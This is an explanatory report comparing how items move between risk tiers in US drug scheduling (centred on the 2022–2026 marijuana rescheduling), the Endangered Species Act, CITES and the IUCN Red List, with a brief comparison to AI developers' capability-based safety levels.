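# Moving drugs, species and AI models between risk tiers: evidence, petitions, burden of proof and delay

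## What is a tiered hazard regime, and what does moving an item change?

A tiered hazard regime is a set of rules that sorts things into levels by risk and attaches controls to each level. Drug schedules are the best-known case. A substance's schedule determines who may make, prescribe or hold it, and how severely the law punishes anyone who does so without permission. Endangered-species lists have the same structure, but they protect the listed species from people. Since 2023, developers of the most capable AI models have adopted rules of this kind for their own products. In this report, an item is the substance, species or model being classified, and a tier is a level together with its controls.

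Tiers save work because officials write the controls once for each tier and then only have to decide where each item belongs. But this means a great deal depends on that one decision. A drug in the wrong schedule may be out of reach of patients who need it, or too easy to get, until somebody moves it.

### Drug schedules

In the United States, the Controlled Substances Act (CSA) of 1970 has five tiers, from Schedule I, which has the strictest controls, to Schedule V, which has the least strict. Nearly all of the Act's duties and penalties depend on a drug's schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal overview, *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025). The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) assigns a drug to a schedule based on its accepted medical use and its potential for abuse and dependence. Congress can also schedule a drug by statute.

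Schedule I, which includes heroin, is for drugs with no accepted medical use in the United States. People may lawfully produce, supply or possess them only within federally approved research. Doctors can prescribe drugs in Schedule II, such as oxycodone, but pharmacists may not refill the prescription, and the DEA caps how much manufacturers can make each year. Prescriptions for drugs in Schedules III and IV, such as ketamine and tramadol, allow up to five refills in six months. Congress excluded alcohol and tobacco from the Act by name.

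The five schedules are not a ranking of harm. Cocaine is in Schedule II rather than Schedule I because it has a medical use. When the Department of Health and Human Services evaluated marijuana in 2023, it compared the drug with others in several schedules and found that the order of harms did not consistently follow the order of the schedules.

The CSA is backed by two United Nations treaties with their own schedules, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), a final rule on marijuana, lists the Single Convention's requirements for a drug in that treaty's Schedule I. A member country must confine the drug to medical and scientific purposes, license its makers and distributors, set production quotas, require prescriptions, and issue a permit for every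 import and export. Unlike in the CSA, the strictest schedule in the Single Convention is Schedule IV, which adds restrictions for certain drugs already in the treaty's Schedule I.

That same rule shows what changing tiers does in practice. Until April 2026 nearly all marijuana was in Schedule I of the CSA. The rule moved marijuana products approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and marijuana under a state medical licence to Schedule III. DEA-registered practitioners can now prescribe the approved products. Forty states had already legalised medical marijuana, and their licensees gained a fast route to federal registration. Scientists federally registered to study marijuana may get it from a federally registered state licensee without risking liability. For many businesses the tax effect may matter most, because the tax code denies ordinary deductions to anyone trafficking in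 Schedule I or II drugs, but not Schedule III drugs.

The move left one control in place, the requirement for permits to import and export cannabis. The CSA does not require these permits for every Schedule III drug, but the Single Convention requires them for cannabis, which is still in the treaty's Schedule I. The DEA therefore wrote a special permit requirement into the same rule. An item can be in two regimes at once, and moving it to a looser tier in one does not remove its obligations under the other.

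All other marijuana remains in the CSA's Schedule I. A wider proposal to reschedule it was still before a judge in November 2026, when the DEA and its opponents filed their final briefs (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

### Species lists

The US Endangered Species Act (ESA) of 1973 has two tiers. An endangered species is in danger of extinction, and a threatened species is likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. The Fish and Wildlife Service runs the list for most species and the National Marine Fisheries Service for most marine ones. For both tiers, federal agencies must make sure that projects they fund or license do not jeopardise the species. The tiers differ more in their rules on unauthorised "take", which covers killing, capturing and harming an animal. The Act forbids anyone to take an endangered animal without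 authorisation, but the ban applies to a threatened animal only if the responsible agency extends it by regulation.

For a long time the Fish and Wildlife Service used a "blanket rule" that gave threatened species most of the protection of endangered ones unless it wrote a special rule. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026), the Service dropped the blanket rule for new listings in 2019, restored it in 2024 and dropped it again from 20 August 2026. In *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* (2026), the Department of the Interior defends the latest change by arguing that the default "incorrectly treated" threatened species as endangered.

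Under the blanket rule, moving a species from endangered to threatened made little practical difference unless the Service chose otherwise. Now the species keeps only the protections in a rule written specifically for it. The Service intends to issue that rule together with the reclassification, but Beveridge & Diamond point out that it is not required to and that no other deadline applies. If the species-specific rule came late, the species would not be covered by the ban on take until the rule was issued.

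The controls attached to a tier can also change while every item stays in its tier. In July 2026 both agencies withdrew their regulatory definition of "harm". According to another law firm, Bracewell (2026), changing a species' habitat no longer counts as take by itself. Listing a species as endangered therefore protects it less than before.

The ESA is one country's law. Trade across borders falls under CITES, the *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*, in InforMEA's online text, which dates from 1973 and has 185 parties by the count of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025). CITES has three tiers, which it calls appendices:

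- Appendix I is for species threatened with extinction that trade affects or may affect. Each shipment needs an export permit and an import permit, and the importing country may not issue its permit if the purpose is primarily commercial.
- Appendix II is for species that could come to be threatened unless countries control the trade, and for some that need control because of their connection with trade in those species, lookalikes among them. Commercial trade is lawful, but the exporting country must first find that the animal or plant was legally obtained and that the export will not harm the species' survival. Most CITES species are here, lions and many corals included, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES Appendices*.
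- Appendix III is for species that a single country already protects and wants help with. That country issues export permits, and traders elsewhere need only a certificate of origin.

The whale shark moved from Appendix II to Appendix I on 5 March 2026, as listed in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026). Before that date, a country could permit commercial exports of whale shark products if its scientists judged the trade harmless to the species. Since then, importing countries have had to refuse commercial imports. SPREP, the Pacific islands' intergovernmental environment body, describes the result as a prohibition on commercial international trade. National law still determines whether someone can catch a whale shark in a country's own waters and sell it at home, because CITES does not restrict either. This is where CITES differs most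 from the ESA, whose ban on take restricts the killing itself.

SPREP includes several wedgefish in the same prohibition, although they stayed in Appendix II. The conference attached a note to their listing that sets the export quota for wild-caught commercial specimens at zero. For a trader in wild-caught fish, the effect is much the same as an Appendix I listing. An item's tier is therefore only a first guide to the controls on it, and a comparison of regimes also has to look at notes and exceptions.

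The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), the best-known of these lists, grades species by extinction risk, from Least Concern up to Extinct. It has "no legal ramifications", according to Discover Wildlife's *The IUCN Red List*, although a category may help a species qualify for some conservation funds. Governments and treaty bodies also use the list as a guide. In the IUCN's *Guidelines for Appropriate Uses of Red List Data*, "threatened" covers three categories, Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered, whereas in the American ESA it is the tier below endangered. This comparison includes the Red List because it has a method for deciding when a species' category should change, which several of the legal regimes lack.

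### AI frameworks

Frontier-safety frameworks apply the same structure to AI. In each framework, a developer names capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, and commits to safeguards once a model reaches one. The safeguards usually combine security against theft of the model with limits on what users can get it to do. Anthropic introduced tiers called AI Safety Levels in 2023 and modelled them loosely on biosafety levels, the four grades of containment that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. In both systems, a higher number means stricter controls. The analogy is weaker on who decides, because in these frameworks the developer both writes the thresholds and judges whether its own model has crossed them.

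### Upgrade, downgrade and removal

Some regimes number their strictest tier one and others give it the highest number, so "upgrade" and "downgrade" here refer to strictness. An upgrade is a move to a stricter tier. A downgrade is a move to a less strict tier within the regime. Removal takes the item out of the regime.

| Regime | Strictest tier | Upgrade | Downgrade | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
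| Controlled Substances Act | Schedule I | III to II | I to III (some marijuana, 2026) | Out of all five schedules |
| Single Convention | Schedule IV, on top of Schedule I | Schedule I drug added to IV | Out of IV, still in I (cannabis, 2020) | Out of every schedule |
| Endangered Species Act | Endangered | Threatened to endangered | Endangered to threatened | Off the list (lesser prairie-chicken, 2026) |
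| CITES | Appendix I | II to I (whale shark, 2026) | I to II (Guadalupe fur seal, 2026) | Out of the appendices (bontebok, 2026) |
| AI Safety Levels | Highest number | Level 2 to level 3 | Level 3 to level 2 | No clear equivalent |

A species can be removed from a list without having recovered. The CITES conference that removed the bontebok, a South African antelope, from Appendix II also removed the Caribbean monk seal, which is extinct, from Appendix I. The lesser prairie-chicken left the American list because of a court order, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) noted that the protections of the Endangered Species Act (ESA) no longer applied to either of its two listed populations. A downgrade in one regime can also leave a species' status in another unchanged. The Guadalupe fur seal was moved down to CITES Appendix II in March 2026 but is still listed as threatened under the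 ESA.

An item also does not have to move as a whole. African elephants in Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe are in Appendix II, while all other African elephants are in Appendix I. Marijuana can now be in Schedule I or Schedule III depending on whether its grower has a state medical licence. The decision therefore includes how to define the item, and a narrow definition lets a regulator loosen controls where it is confident and keep them elsewhere.

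### Five features for comparison

The regimes differ less in having tiers than in how they let items move between them. Five features capture most of the difference.

1. The test applied, meaning what has to be true of an item before it belongs in a tier. For drugs it is medical use and abuse potential, for species the risk of extinction, for AI models what the model is able to do. Regimes also differ in what they keep out of the test. Cost may play no part in deciding whether a species is threatened under the ESA, though the Fish and Wildlife Service must now weigh it when choosing the protections that follow.

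2. Who may start a change. Any interested party can petition the DEA to reschedule a drug. Only a member country can propose an amendment to Appendix I or II of CITES.

3. Who must prove what. This is the burden of proof, and it matters most when the evidence is thin, because it then settles the outcome. An amendment to Appendix I or II needs two-thirds of the votes cast, in whichever direction it would move the species, so a proposal that leaves many countries in doubt tends to leave the species where it is.

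4. The deadline. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *The Petition Process* (2025) gives the agency 90 days, where practicable, to decide whether a petition to list a species deserves a full review, and a year from receipt to say whether listing is warranted. Ordinary scheduling of a drug can take years, the Congressional Research Service found.

5. The item's status while the decision is pending. If the Fish and Wildlife Service finds that a species deserves listing but that other species are more urgent, the species becomes a "candidate". The Service looks at it again each year, and until it is listed the ban on take does not cover it. American drug law can work the other way round: faced with an imminent hazard to public safety, the DEA may put a substance in Schedule I temporarily, before the full scheduling process has run.

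## What evidence moves a drug between schedules?

The Controlled Substances Act (CSA) uses evidence of medical use to separate Schedule I from the other four schedules, and evidence about abuse and dependence to distinguish among those four. Marijuana has been the hardest case because federal agencies have looked at much the same research and disagreed over whether it shows that the drug has a medical use.

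### The findings and the eight factors

The DEA has to make three findings before it can put a drug in a schedule by the ordinary route.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Currently accepted medical use in the US | Safety or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety for use under medical supervision |
| II | High | Yes, possibly with severe restrictions | Abuse may lead to severe psychological or physical dependence |
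| III | Less than drugs in I and II | Yes | Abuse may lead to moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence |
| IV | Low relative to III | Yes | Limited dependence relative to III |
| V | Low relative to IV | Yes | Limited dependence relative to IV |

Most of these findings are comparisons. A drug qualifies for Schedule III if its potential for abuse is less than that of drugs in Schedules I and II, but the Act neither defines "potential for abuse" nor provides a scale for measuring the difference. The House committee that reported the bill in 1970 suggested some signs of it, including people taking a drug in amounts that endanger their health, supplies being diverted from legal channels, and people taking a drug on their own initiative rather than on medical advice. Federal evaluations have regularly quoted that passage since.

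The table also has no row for a drug with a modest potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The DEA has long put such drugs in Schedule I, reasoning that Congress made no other schedule for drugs without a medical use. Evidence that a Schedule I drug does less harm than others in the schedule is therefore not enough to move it out, because somebody has to establish a medical use first.

To reach the findings, officials work through eight factors that the Act lists:

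1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
2. scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect
3. the state of current scientific knowledge about it
4. its history and current pattern of abuse
5. the scope, duration and significance of abuse
6. the risk to public health
7. its potential to cause psychological or physical dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled drug, meaning a chemical from which people make one

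Medical use is not on the list, although it overlaps with a factor that is, the state of scientific knowledge. Evaluators assess medical use separately because the findings depend on it. The list also omits the cost of enforcing a ban and what patients lose under one.

### Who weighs the evidence

The Attorney General has delegated scheduling to the DEA, part of the Department of Justice. Before the DEA can start the ordinary procedure, it must ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation. HHS is responsible for assessing the drug's pharmacology, the state of scientific knowledge about it, its risk to public health, its potential to cause dependence, and whether it is a precursor of a controlled substance. Both agencies assess the drug's potential for abuse and the history and scale of its abuse. HHS covers the scientific side of these questions,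 and the DEA adds its own evidence, such as seizures and thefts from pharmacies.

An office in the FDA called the Controlled Substance Staff does most of HHS's share of the work. According to slides by Chiapperino, an FDA official, the staff draft the eight-factor analysis, consult the National Institute on Drug Abuse and seek its agreement. The Assistant Secretary for Health then signs the recommendation that goes to the DEA.

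The DEA reviews the evaluation alongside its own data. If it sees substantial evidence for a change, it publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. Scheduling then proceeds by formal rulemaking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). An interested party can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, with sworn witnesses and cross-examination, whereas most American regulations need only a round of written comments. The judge makes a recommendation, the DEA's administrator decides, and anyone the final rule harms can ask a federal appeals court to review it.

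### How far HHS binds the DEA

Under the Act, HHS's recommendations bind the DEA on scientific and medical matters, and if HHS recommends against controlling a drug at all, the DEA may not control it. The legal scholar Marks describes the two agencies' powers as non-overlapping and the DEA's leading role as partly an appearance.

It is less clear how long HHS's scientific and medical determinations bind the DEA. If they bind it throughout, a hearing with sworn witnesses has little point on scientific questions, but letting the DEA reopen all of those questions would leave the word "binding" in the Act with little effect. In April 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions other executive agencies treat as authoritative, concluded that the determinations bind the DEA until it begins formal rulemaking. After that, the DEA may depart from them but must still give them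 "significant deference".

The DEA cannot reject HHS's scientific findings at the outset on the grounds that its own pharmacologists read the studies differently. It might be able to reject them after a hearing, but it would need evidence from the record strong enough to overcome the deference owed to HHS. No one has yet established how strong that evidence must be.

### Two tests for accepted medical use

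The same opinion dealt with a second dispute, over the meaning of "currently accepted medical use". The DEA adopted its test in 1992, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 1994. A drug passes the test if the FDA has approved it. Without approval, it must meet all five of the DEA's conditions. In 2016, the DEA found that marijuana met none of them and denied petitions to reschedule it.

| Condition in the five-part test | The DEA's finding on marijuana, 2016 |
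|---|---|
| The drug's chemistry is known and reproducible | No: the plant's chemical make-up varies between strains |
| There are adequate safety studies | No |
| Adequate and well-controlled studies prove that it works | No: the existing trials were preliminary |
| Qualified experts accept the drug | No: there was no consensus among them |
| The scientific evidence is widely available | No: not in enough detail for outside experts to scrutinise |

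In 2023 HHS used a two-part test. Officials under the Assistant Secretary for Health looked for widespread current medical use by licensed practitioners, within programmes that states or other US jurisdictions had authorised. The FDA then looked for "some credible scientific support" for using the drug to treat at least one of the conditions those practitioners were treating with it.

Marijuana passed both parts. HHS counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorized to recommend it to more than six million registered patients in 43 jurisdictions. The FDA reviewed the research on seven conditions and found credible support for three, which the DEA (2026) lists as chronic pain, loss of appetite related to a medical condition, and nausea and vomiting with chemotherapy. HHS added that these findings did not mean marijuana would meet the FDA's standard for approving a medicine.

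The tests give different results because they give the same facts different weight. A small, short trial in which inhaled cannabis relieves nerve pain counts for little under the DEA's five-part test, because it is not the kind of study that proves a drug works, but it is credible support under HHS's two-part test. Variation between strains is enough for cannabis to fail the DEA's test, whereas HHS's has no requirement about chemistry. The six million patients in state programmes satisfy one of the two parts of HHS's test, but under the DEA's they matter only so far as they persuade qualified experts.

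The choice of test decided whether marijuana could leave Schedule I. Some of the evidence changed between 2016 and 2023, as more states opened programmes and more trials appeared, but that does not explain the different results. *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026), from The Drug Report, a news site opposed to rescheduling, recounts testimony from the 2026 hearing. The FDA official who oversaw the marijuana review acknowledged that the agency had set aside the five-part test and used the newer one. Days later, a DEA pharmacologist testified that marijuana fails every scientific test the DEA uses to establish medical use.

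The Office of Legal Counsel sided with HHS. It called the DEA's approach "impermissibly narrow" because it left out widespread clinical experience under the supervision of state medical regulators, and it found that passing the two-part test is enough to show an accepted medical use, even if the drug fails the DEA's test. The Act's wording gives this view some support. Congress wrote "accepted" rather than "approved", and the separate phrase would add almost nothing if it covered only drugs that could win FDA approval.

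A serious objection from opponents, though, is that the number of practitioners taking part partly reflects political success, because voters and legislators created many of the state programmes, often by ballot measure. A campaign that persuades enough states could meet the first half of the test for another Schedule I drug, and the second half requires only "some" credible support, which is a lenient standard. The FDA's review partly addresses this objection, because four of the seven conditions did not pass. Accepted medical use also removes a drug only from Schedule I, and the drug can still be placed in Schedule II, which includes fentanyl.

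Courts don't have to accept the opinion. In 1994 the appeals court deferred to the DEA's reading of "currently accepted medical use" because judges then had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous phrase if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in June 2024, two months after the opinion. A court that takes up the marijuana case will have to decide for itself what the phrase means, and might adopt either test or neither.

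### Why HHS chose Schedule III

After HHS found that marijuana had a medical use, it still had to choose among four schedules. It compared marijuana with heroin from Schedule I, cocaine and several opioids from Schedule II, ketamine from Schedule III, and sedatives and the painkiller tramadol from Schedule IV. The Drug Enforcement Administration summarises the results in its April 2026 rule. Far more people used marijuana than any other illicit drug in the comparison, and in a 2022 national survey 30 per cent of those who used it nonmedically did so on 20 or more days a month. Yet marijuana ranked among the lowest for overdose deaths and for the likelihood of a serious substance use disorder. It also ranked among the lowest for emergency visits and hospital stays after HHS adjusted for how many people use each drug. Heroin, cocaine and oxycodone typically ranked highest.

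HHS acknowledged that these rankings are limited because a different population uses each drug and the order changes from one database to another. It judged all the data together, without a formula, and concluded that marijuana, though widely abused, leads to fewer serious outcomes than the drugs in Schedules I and II. The comparison covered very strong products, because the survey and hospital data included people who used them.

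HHS found that people who stop using marijuana after heavy, long-term use commonly sleep badly, lose their appetite and become irritable. The symptoms peak within two to six days and fade over one to two weeks. Withdrawal follows roughly the same course as tobacco withdrawal and is much milder than alcohol withdrawal, which can cause seizures and death. HHS did not think most users become highly dependent psychologically, but it concluded that marijuana can cause moderate or low physical dependence. That meets the dependence criterion for Schedule III, because the Act accepts either one.

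HHS evaluated the marijuana plant and its derivatives as a whole and recommended moving all of them to Schedule III. None of this evidence is specific to medical marijuana.

### From the 2022 request to the April 2026 order

The marijuana case began in October 2022, when the president requested a review, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026). HHS sent its recommendation to the DEA on 29 August 2023. In May 2024, a month after the legal opinion, the Justice Department proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III. Attorney General Merrick Garland signed the proposal, although the DEA's administrator normally signs such proposals.

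The DEA planned hearings for January 2025, but the judge stayed the proceeding and they never took place. The proposal then made no progress for most of a year. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for all necessary steps to move marijuana to Schedule III "expeditiously" (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

On 23 April 2026 Todd Blanche, the Acting Attorney General, moved approved and state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III under a separate CSA provision for drugs that the United States must control under the international drug treaties. The provision allows the Attorney General to put such a drug in whichever schedule seems most appropriate for meeting the treaty obligations, without the usual findings or procedure. The order took effect on publication, with no hearing. The 2024 proposal, which would cover all marijuana, stayed open, and the department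 announced a new hearing on it.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) relies on a 1972 opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel to loosen controls under a power that exists to make sure the country controls drugs strictly enough. The Office found that the provision is not limited to drugs newly added to a treaty. The DEA also has a precedent from 2018, when it used the same power to put FDA-approved medicines containing cannabidiol, a cannabis compound that does not intoxicate, in Schedule V.

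The order is legally weakest on the role of HHS. In 1977 a federal appeals court held that the DEA must still ask HHS for an evaluation when more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty, and Blanche conceded that several would do so here. The order's first answer is that the court relied on legislative history when the text of the Act is plain. Its second is that HHS had already supplied an evaluation in 2023, which met the requirement anyway. The second answer is much safer, but HHS had not considered whether the state-licensed part of the supply should be in a different schedule from the rest.

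Blanche drew the line there mostly because of the Single Convention, a treaty that requires production quotas and a government monopoly on buying the cannabis harvest. Leaving unlicensed marijuana in Schedule I kept the existing quota and purchasing systems in place. The order left out synthetic THC, a laboratory-made version of marijuana's main intoxicant, because HHS had not evaluated it.

The part of the order covering FDA-approved products changed little at first. Existing approved medicines had already left Schedule I, so the Congressional Research Service concludes that this part appears to cover only products the FDA may approve in future. Nearly all the immediate effect came from the part covering state-licensed marijuana, for which the two tests for medical use give different results. The department used the treaty power, so it did not have to defend the two-part test before rescheduling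 that marijuana.

The DEA also states in the order that if a judge strikes down or suspends one part, the rest should stand.

### The 2026 hearing

The hearing on the wider proposal opened on 29 June 2026 before Derek Julius, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, and ran into July. The DEA argued for the move to Schedule III, and several outside parties argued against it. The DEA admitted no outside supporters of rescheduling, according to NORML's *Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings* (2026). NORML campaigns for looser marijuana laws and was among the groups the DEA turned away.

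In its closing brief in August, the DEA argued that marijuana has at least one accepted medical use and so "can no longer remain" in Schedule I. It relied on the ten-month HHS study and on its duty to give HHS significant deference. But a DEA pharmacologist had testified that marijuana fails the agency's tests. Hasse (2026) compared the briefs in *Marijuana Rescheduling* and found that the pharmacologist appears once in the DEA's and 25 times in the opponents'. The DEA also attacked the credibility of nearly every opposing witness, but quoted several of them to support its case for medical use.

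The pharmacologist's evidence is less damaging to the proposal than one might expect from 25 citations. Testimony that marijuana fails the stricter five-part test does not defeat the proposal if the two-part test is lawful. But if a court restores the five-part test, the testimony could be decisive, because it would come from the DEA's own scientist. Julius can hardly avoid the question of which test applies, though he can rely on the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion.

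### The Government Accountability Office's report

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study of drug scheduling on 23 September, after the parties had finished their closing arguments. Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026) gives the study's main figures. GAO reviewed 208 substances on which the DEA acted between 2020 and 2025. The law required the DEA to request and consider an HHS evaluation for 95 of them, and it did so every time. The other 113 presumably went through routes that do not require one, such as temporary or treaty scheduling. The DEA had published final decisions on 84 substances, and all 84 matched HHS's recommendations.

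That is good evidence that the two agencies follow the law, but weaker evidence that they reach the same view independently. The DEA must accept HHS's scientific findings in the early stages, so the rules push the agencies towards agreement. The figure also covers only finished cases, so it does not show disputes that hold up a decision for years.

GAO criticized the DEA for having no written policies or procedures for how its staff evaluate or schedule substances, and the FDA for having none for how its staff carry out evaluations or develop recommendations. New FDA staff learn the eight-factor analysis from colleagues. The agreement under which the FDA consults the National Institute on Drug Abuse is more than forty years old and mentions offices that no longer exist.

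The FDA has never defined "potential for abuse". Its officials told GAO that they use "professional judgment", and admitted that this causes problems when a substance, such as the veterinary sedative xylazine, does not resemble anything already in the schedules. Most scheduling evidence is comparative, so evaluators can manage without a definition when there are similar drugs to compare a substance with. When there are none, they have much less to guide them, and two careful teams could reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

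The DEA told GAO that it could work this way because the Act was clear enough and its staff were qualified enough. The FDA said that each evaluation was too individual for a written policy. But GAO warned that future decisions might be inconsistent, and every agency involved accepted its recommendations, according to The Drug Report.

### The stay and the final briefs

Three opponents of rescheduling, all of whom had testified in July, asked Julius to halt the proceeding because of GAO's report. They were the victims' group DUID Victim Voices, the physician Kenneth Finn and the drug-screening association NDASA. Julius granted a stay on 29 September and gave the government two weeks to respond. The report makes no finding about cannabis, as Hasse (2026) pointed out in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*.

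Opponents' most useful material came from what FDA officials had told the auditors about the two-part test. The officials described it as "an additional framework" that had not replaced other methods, and called FDA approval the most straightforward way to show an accepted medical use. An additional method can still show accepted medical use, as the Office of Legal Counsel had said in 2024, so The Drug Report read too much into the remarks when it concluded that the test "was never the standard". The remarks do leave it unclear when the FDA would use one method rather than another, and the lack of written procedures adds to the uncertainty.

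In October Julius refused to reopen the hearing for more testimony. In an order quoted in NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026), he noted that the record already held over 2,500 pages of testimony. But he admitted GAO's report as evidence and allowed short briefs on how much weight it deserves and whether the gaps are "substantial enough to jeopardize the larger process" and affect the marijuana proposal in particular. The briefs were due by 29 October and replies by 5 November, when the stay was to end.

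The DEA says the federal watchdog report does not weaken its rescheduling proposal, according to Angell (2026) in *DEA Says Trump's Marijuana Rescheduling Move Isn't Weakened By Federal Watchdog Report*. Angell also reported that the agency repeated this in its final brief in November, while opponents argued that the procedural failings were beyond repair.

The DEA seems to have the stronger argument here. Although there is no general manual, HHS explained this decision in a long evaluation of marijuana that anyone can read and criticise. The missing definition does not favour either side, because keeping marijuana in Schedule I also requires a finding that its potential for abuse is "high". The opponents' stronger argument is still the one they made in the summer, that HHS changed the test for medical use and marijuana passed only because of that change.

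Julius does not appear to have issued a recommendation by early December 2026.

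## What evidence moves a species up, down or off a list?

Officials who classify a species mostly have to forecast whether it will die out, whereas federal evaluators could judge marijuana partly by comparing it with drugs already in the schedules. The Endangered Species Act (ESA) leaves that forecast to expert judgement, guided by five factors. The Red List relies on numerical thresholds, and its assessors must wait five years before recording a recovery. Under CITES, a species that shows evidence of recovery can be downgraded only if there are also safeguards on trade.

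### The Endangered Species Act's five factors

The Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service must list a species if it meets the definition of endangered or threatened because of any of five factors, alone or in combination. eCFR's *Listing Endangered and Threatened Species and Designating Critical Habitat*, the online text of the federal regulations, gives them as:

1. present or threatened destruction, modification or shrinkage of the species' habitat or range
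2. overuse for commercial, recreational, scientific or educational purposes
3. disease or predation
4. inadequate existing regulation
5. other natural or human causes that affect its survival

These are causes of danger, and none of them has a numerical threshold. An agency could list an abundant animal because a new disease was spreading through it, and decline to list a rare plant whose few sites were secure. Agencies must also consider what states and foreign governments are doing to protect the species. A CITES listing may count as evidence of danger, and how much it counts depends on the treaty's own criteria.

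The fourth factor is especially important when an agency considers loosening controls. Some species are doing well only because the ESA protects them, so the agency has to work out how well state law and other rules would protect them without it.

The Act requires the agencies to decide "solely" on the best scientific and commercial data available. "Commercial" data are data about trade in the species, such as catches and exports, not about business interests. "Available" means that an agency has to decide with the data that exist, even if they are poor. The rule applies to upgrades, downgrades and removals as well as to first listings. Reuters' *A timeline of Trump administration moves to weaken endangered species protections* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered the Interior Department to determine whether gray wolves and Mexican wolves qualify for removal or a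 downgrade and, if so, to begin the process. The Act still requires the department to base that determination only on the data.

### Downgrades, removals and later checks

The agencies use the same five factors to take a species off the list. Under the regulations as they stood in June 2026, the data must support one of four conclusions:

- The species is extinct.
- The species has recovered and no longer meets either definition.
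- New information shows that the listed animal or plant does not meet either definition.
- New information shows that it is not a "species" in the Act's sense, which includes subspecies and, for vertebrates, distinct populations.

A species can leave the list even if its wild population hasn't changed. Botanists might find large colonies that nobody knew about, or geneticists might show that a supposed subspecies is the same as a common one nearby.

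The Act requires the agencies to review every listed species at least once every five years and consider whether its tier is still right. To change the tier after a review, the agency has to propose a rule, take comments and publish a final decision. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service completed this process in 2026 when it moved the rough popcornflower, a wild plant, from endangered to threatened.

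After removing a species because it has recovered, the agency must monitor it for at least five years in cooperation with the states. If the species starts to decline again, the agency can use its emergency power to put it back on the list. This lets the agency correct a mistaken removal, but the Act requires monitoring only for recovered species, not for those removed because the original data were wrong.

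### The 2025 proposal to change the listing rules

The agencies rewrote parts of these regulations in 2019 and again in 2024. In November 2025 they proposed going back to the 2019 text, which would change three parts of the test.

The 2024 text requires the agencies to decide "without reference to possible economic or other impacts", and the first proposed change would delete that phrase. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service says the deletion would match the regulation to the Act, which uses only the word "solely". But the U.S. Department of the Interior's announcement of the proposal, *Administration Revises Endangered Species Act Regulations to Strengthen Certainty*, describes the package as "allowing transparent consideration of economic impacts". A regulation cannot override the Act, so cost still could not lawfully decide whether a species is threatened, but the agencies would be freer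 to publish a cost estimate beside the decision. Officials who have just published a large estimate might become a little more optimistic about the species, and a court would find that hard to detect.

The second change is to the "foreseeable future", the period over which an agency asks whether a species is likely to become endangered. Under the 2024 wording, the period extends as far as the agencies can make "reasonably reliable predictions" about the threats and the species' responses to them. Under the 2019 wording, it extends "only so far" as they can reasonably determine that both the threats and the responses are likely. The agencies describe the two texts as largely the same, and both derive from a 2009 legal opinion. The difference would matter most for slow threats, such as the loss of sea ice that a seal depends on. Scientists may be able to forecast the ice loss further ahead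 than the seals' response to it, and the 2019 wording makes it clearer that the period ends where the shorter forecast does. Fewer species would qualify as threatened if the period were shorter.

The third change would remove recovery as a separate ground for taking a species off the list. The agencies would ask only whether the species is extinct, does not meet the definitions, or is not a species at all. They argue that the standard for removing a species should be the same as for declining to list it, and that a recovered species doesn't meet the definitions anyway. They also object that some people read the old wording to mean that a species must meet every target in its recovery plan before it can leave the list.

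The argument about the standard is sound, since the Act uses the same definitions for listing and delisting. But the agencies would still have to determine whether a species had recovered, because the requirement to monitor it depends on that.

If the agencies finalise the proposal, it will apply only to decisions made afterwards. Reuters' timeline, which runs to 21 September 2026, lists final versions of other rules proposed the same day but not of this one.

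### The Red List's numerical criteria

Red List assessors use only biological criteria. By 2025 they had assessed 172,620 species and classed 48,646 (28 per cent) as threatened, according to the review *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (2026).

Assessors check each species against five criteria, lettered A to E. A species that meets any one of them goes into the highest category for which it qualifies. The main thresholds in the IUCN (2024) guidelines are as follows.

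| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fall in population over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer | 30% or more | 50% or more | 80% or more |
| B. Small range (extent of occurrence), with other signs of trouble | Under 20,000 km² | Under 5,000 km² | Under 100 km² |
| C. Small population that is still declining | Under 10,000 adults | Under 2,500 | Under 250 |
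| D. Very small population | Under 1,000 adults | Under 250 | Under 50 |
| E. Modelled chance of extinction in the wild | 10% in 100 years | 20% in 20 years or five generations | 50% in ten years or three generations |

A generation is roughly the average age of the parents of the current young. Measuring time in generations makes fast-breeding and slow-breeding species easier to compare, because a fall of half in ten years means something different for a vole than for a whale. But three generations of a late-maturing animal can exceed a century, and there may be no population count from the start of that period.

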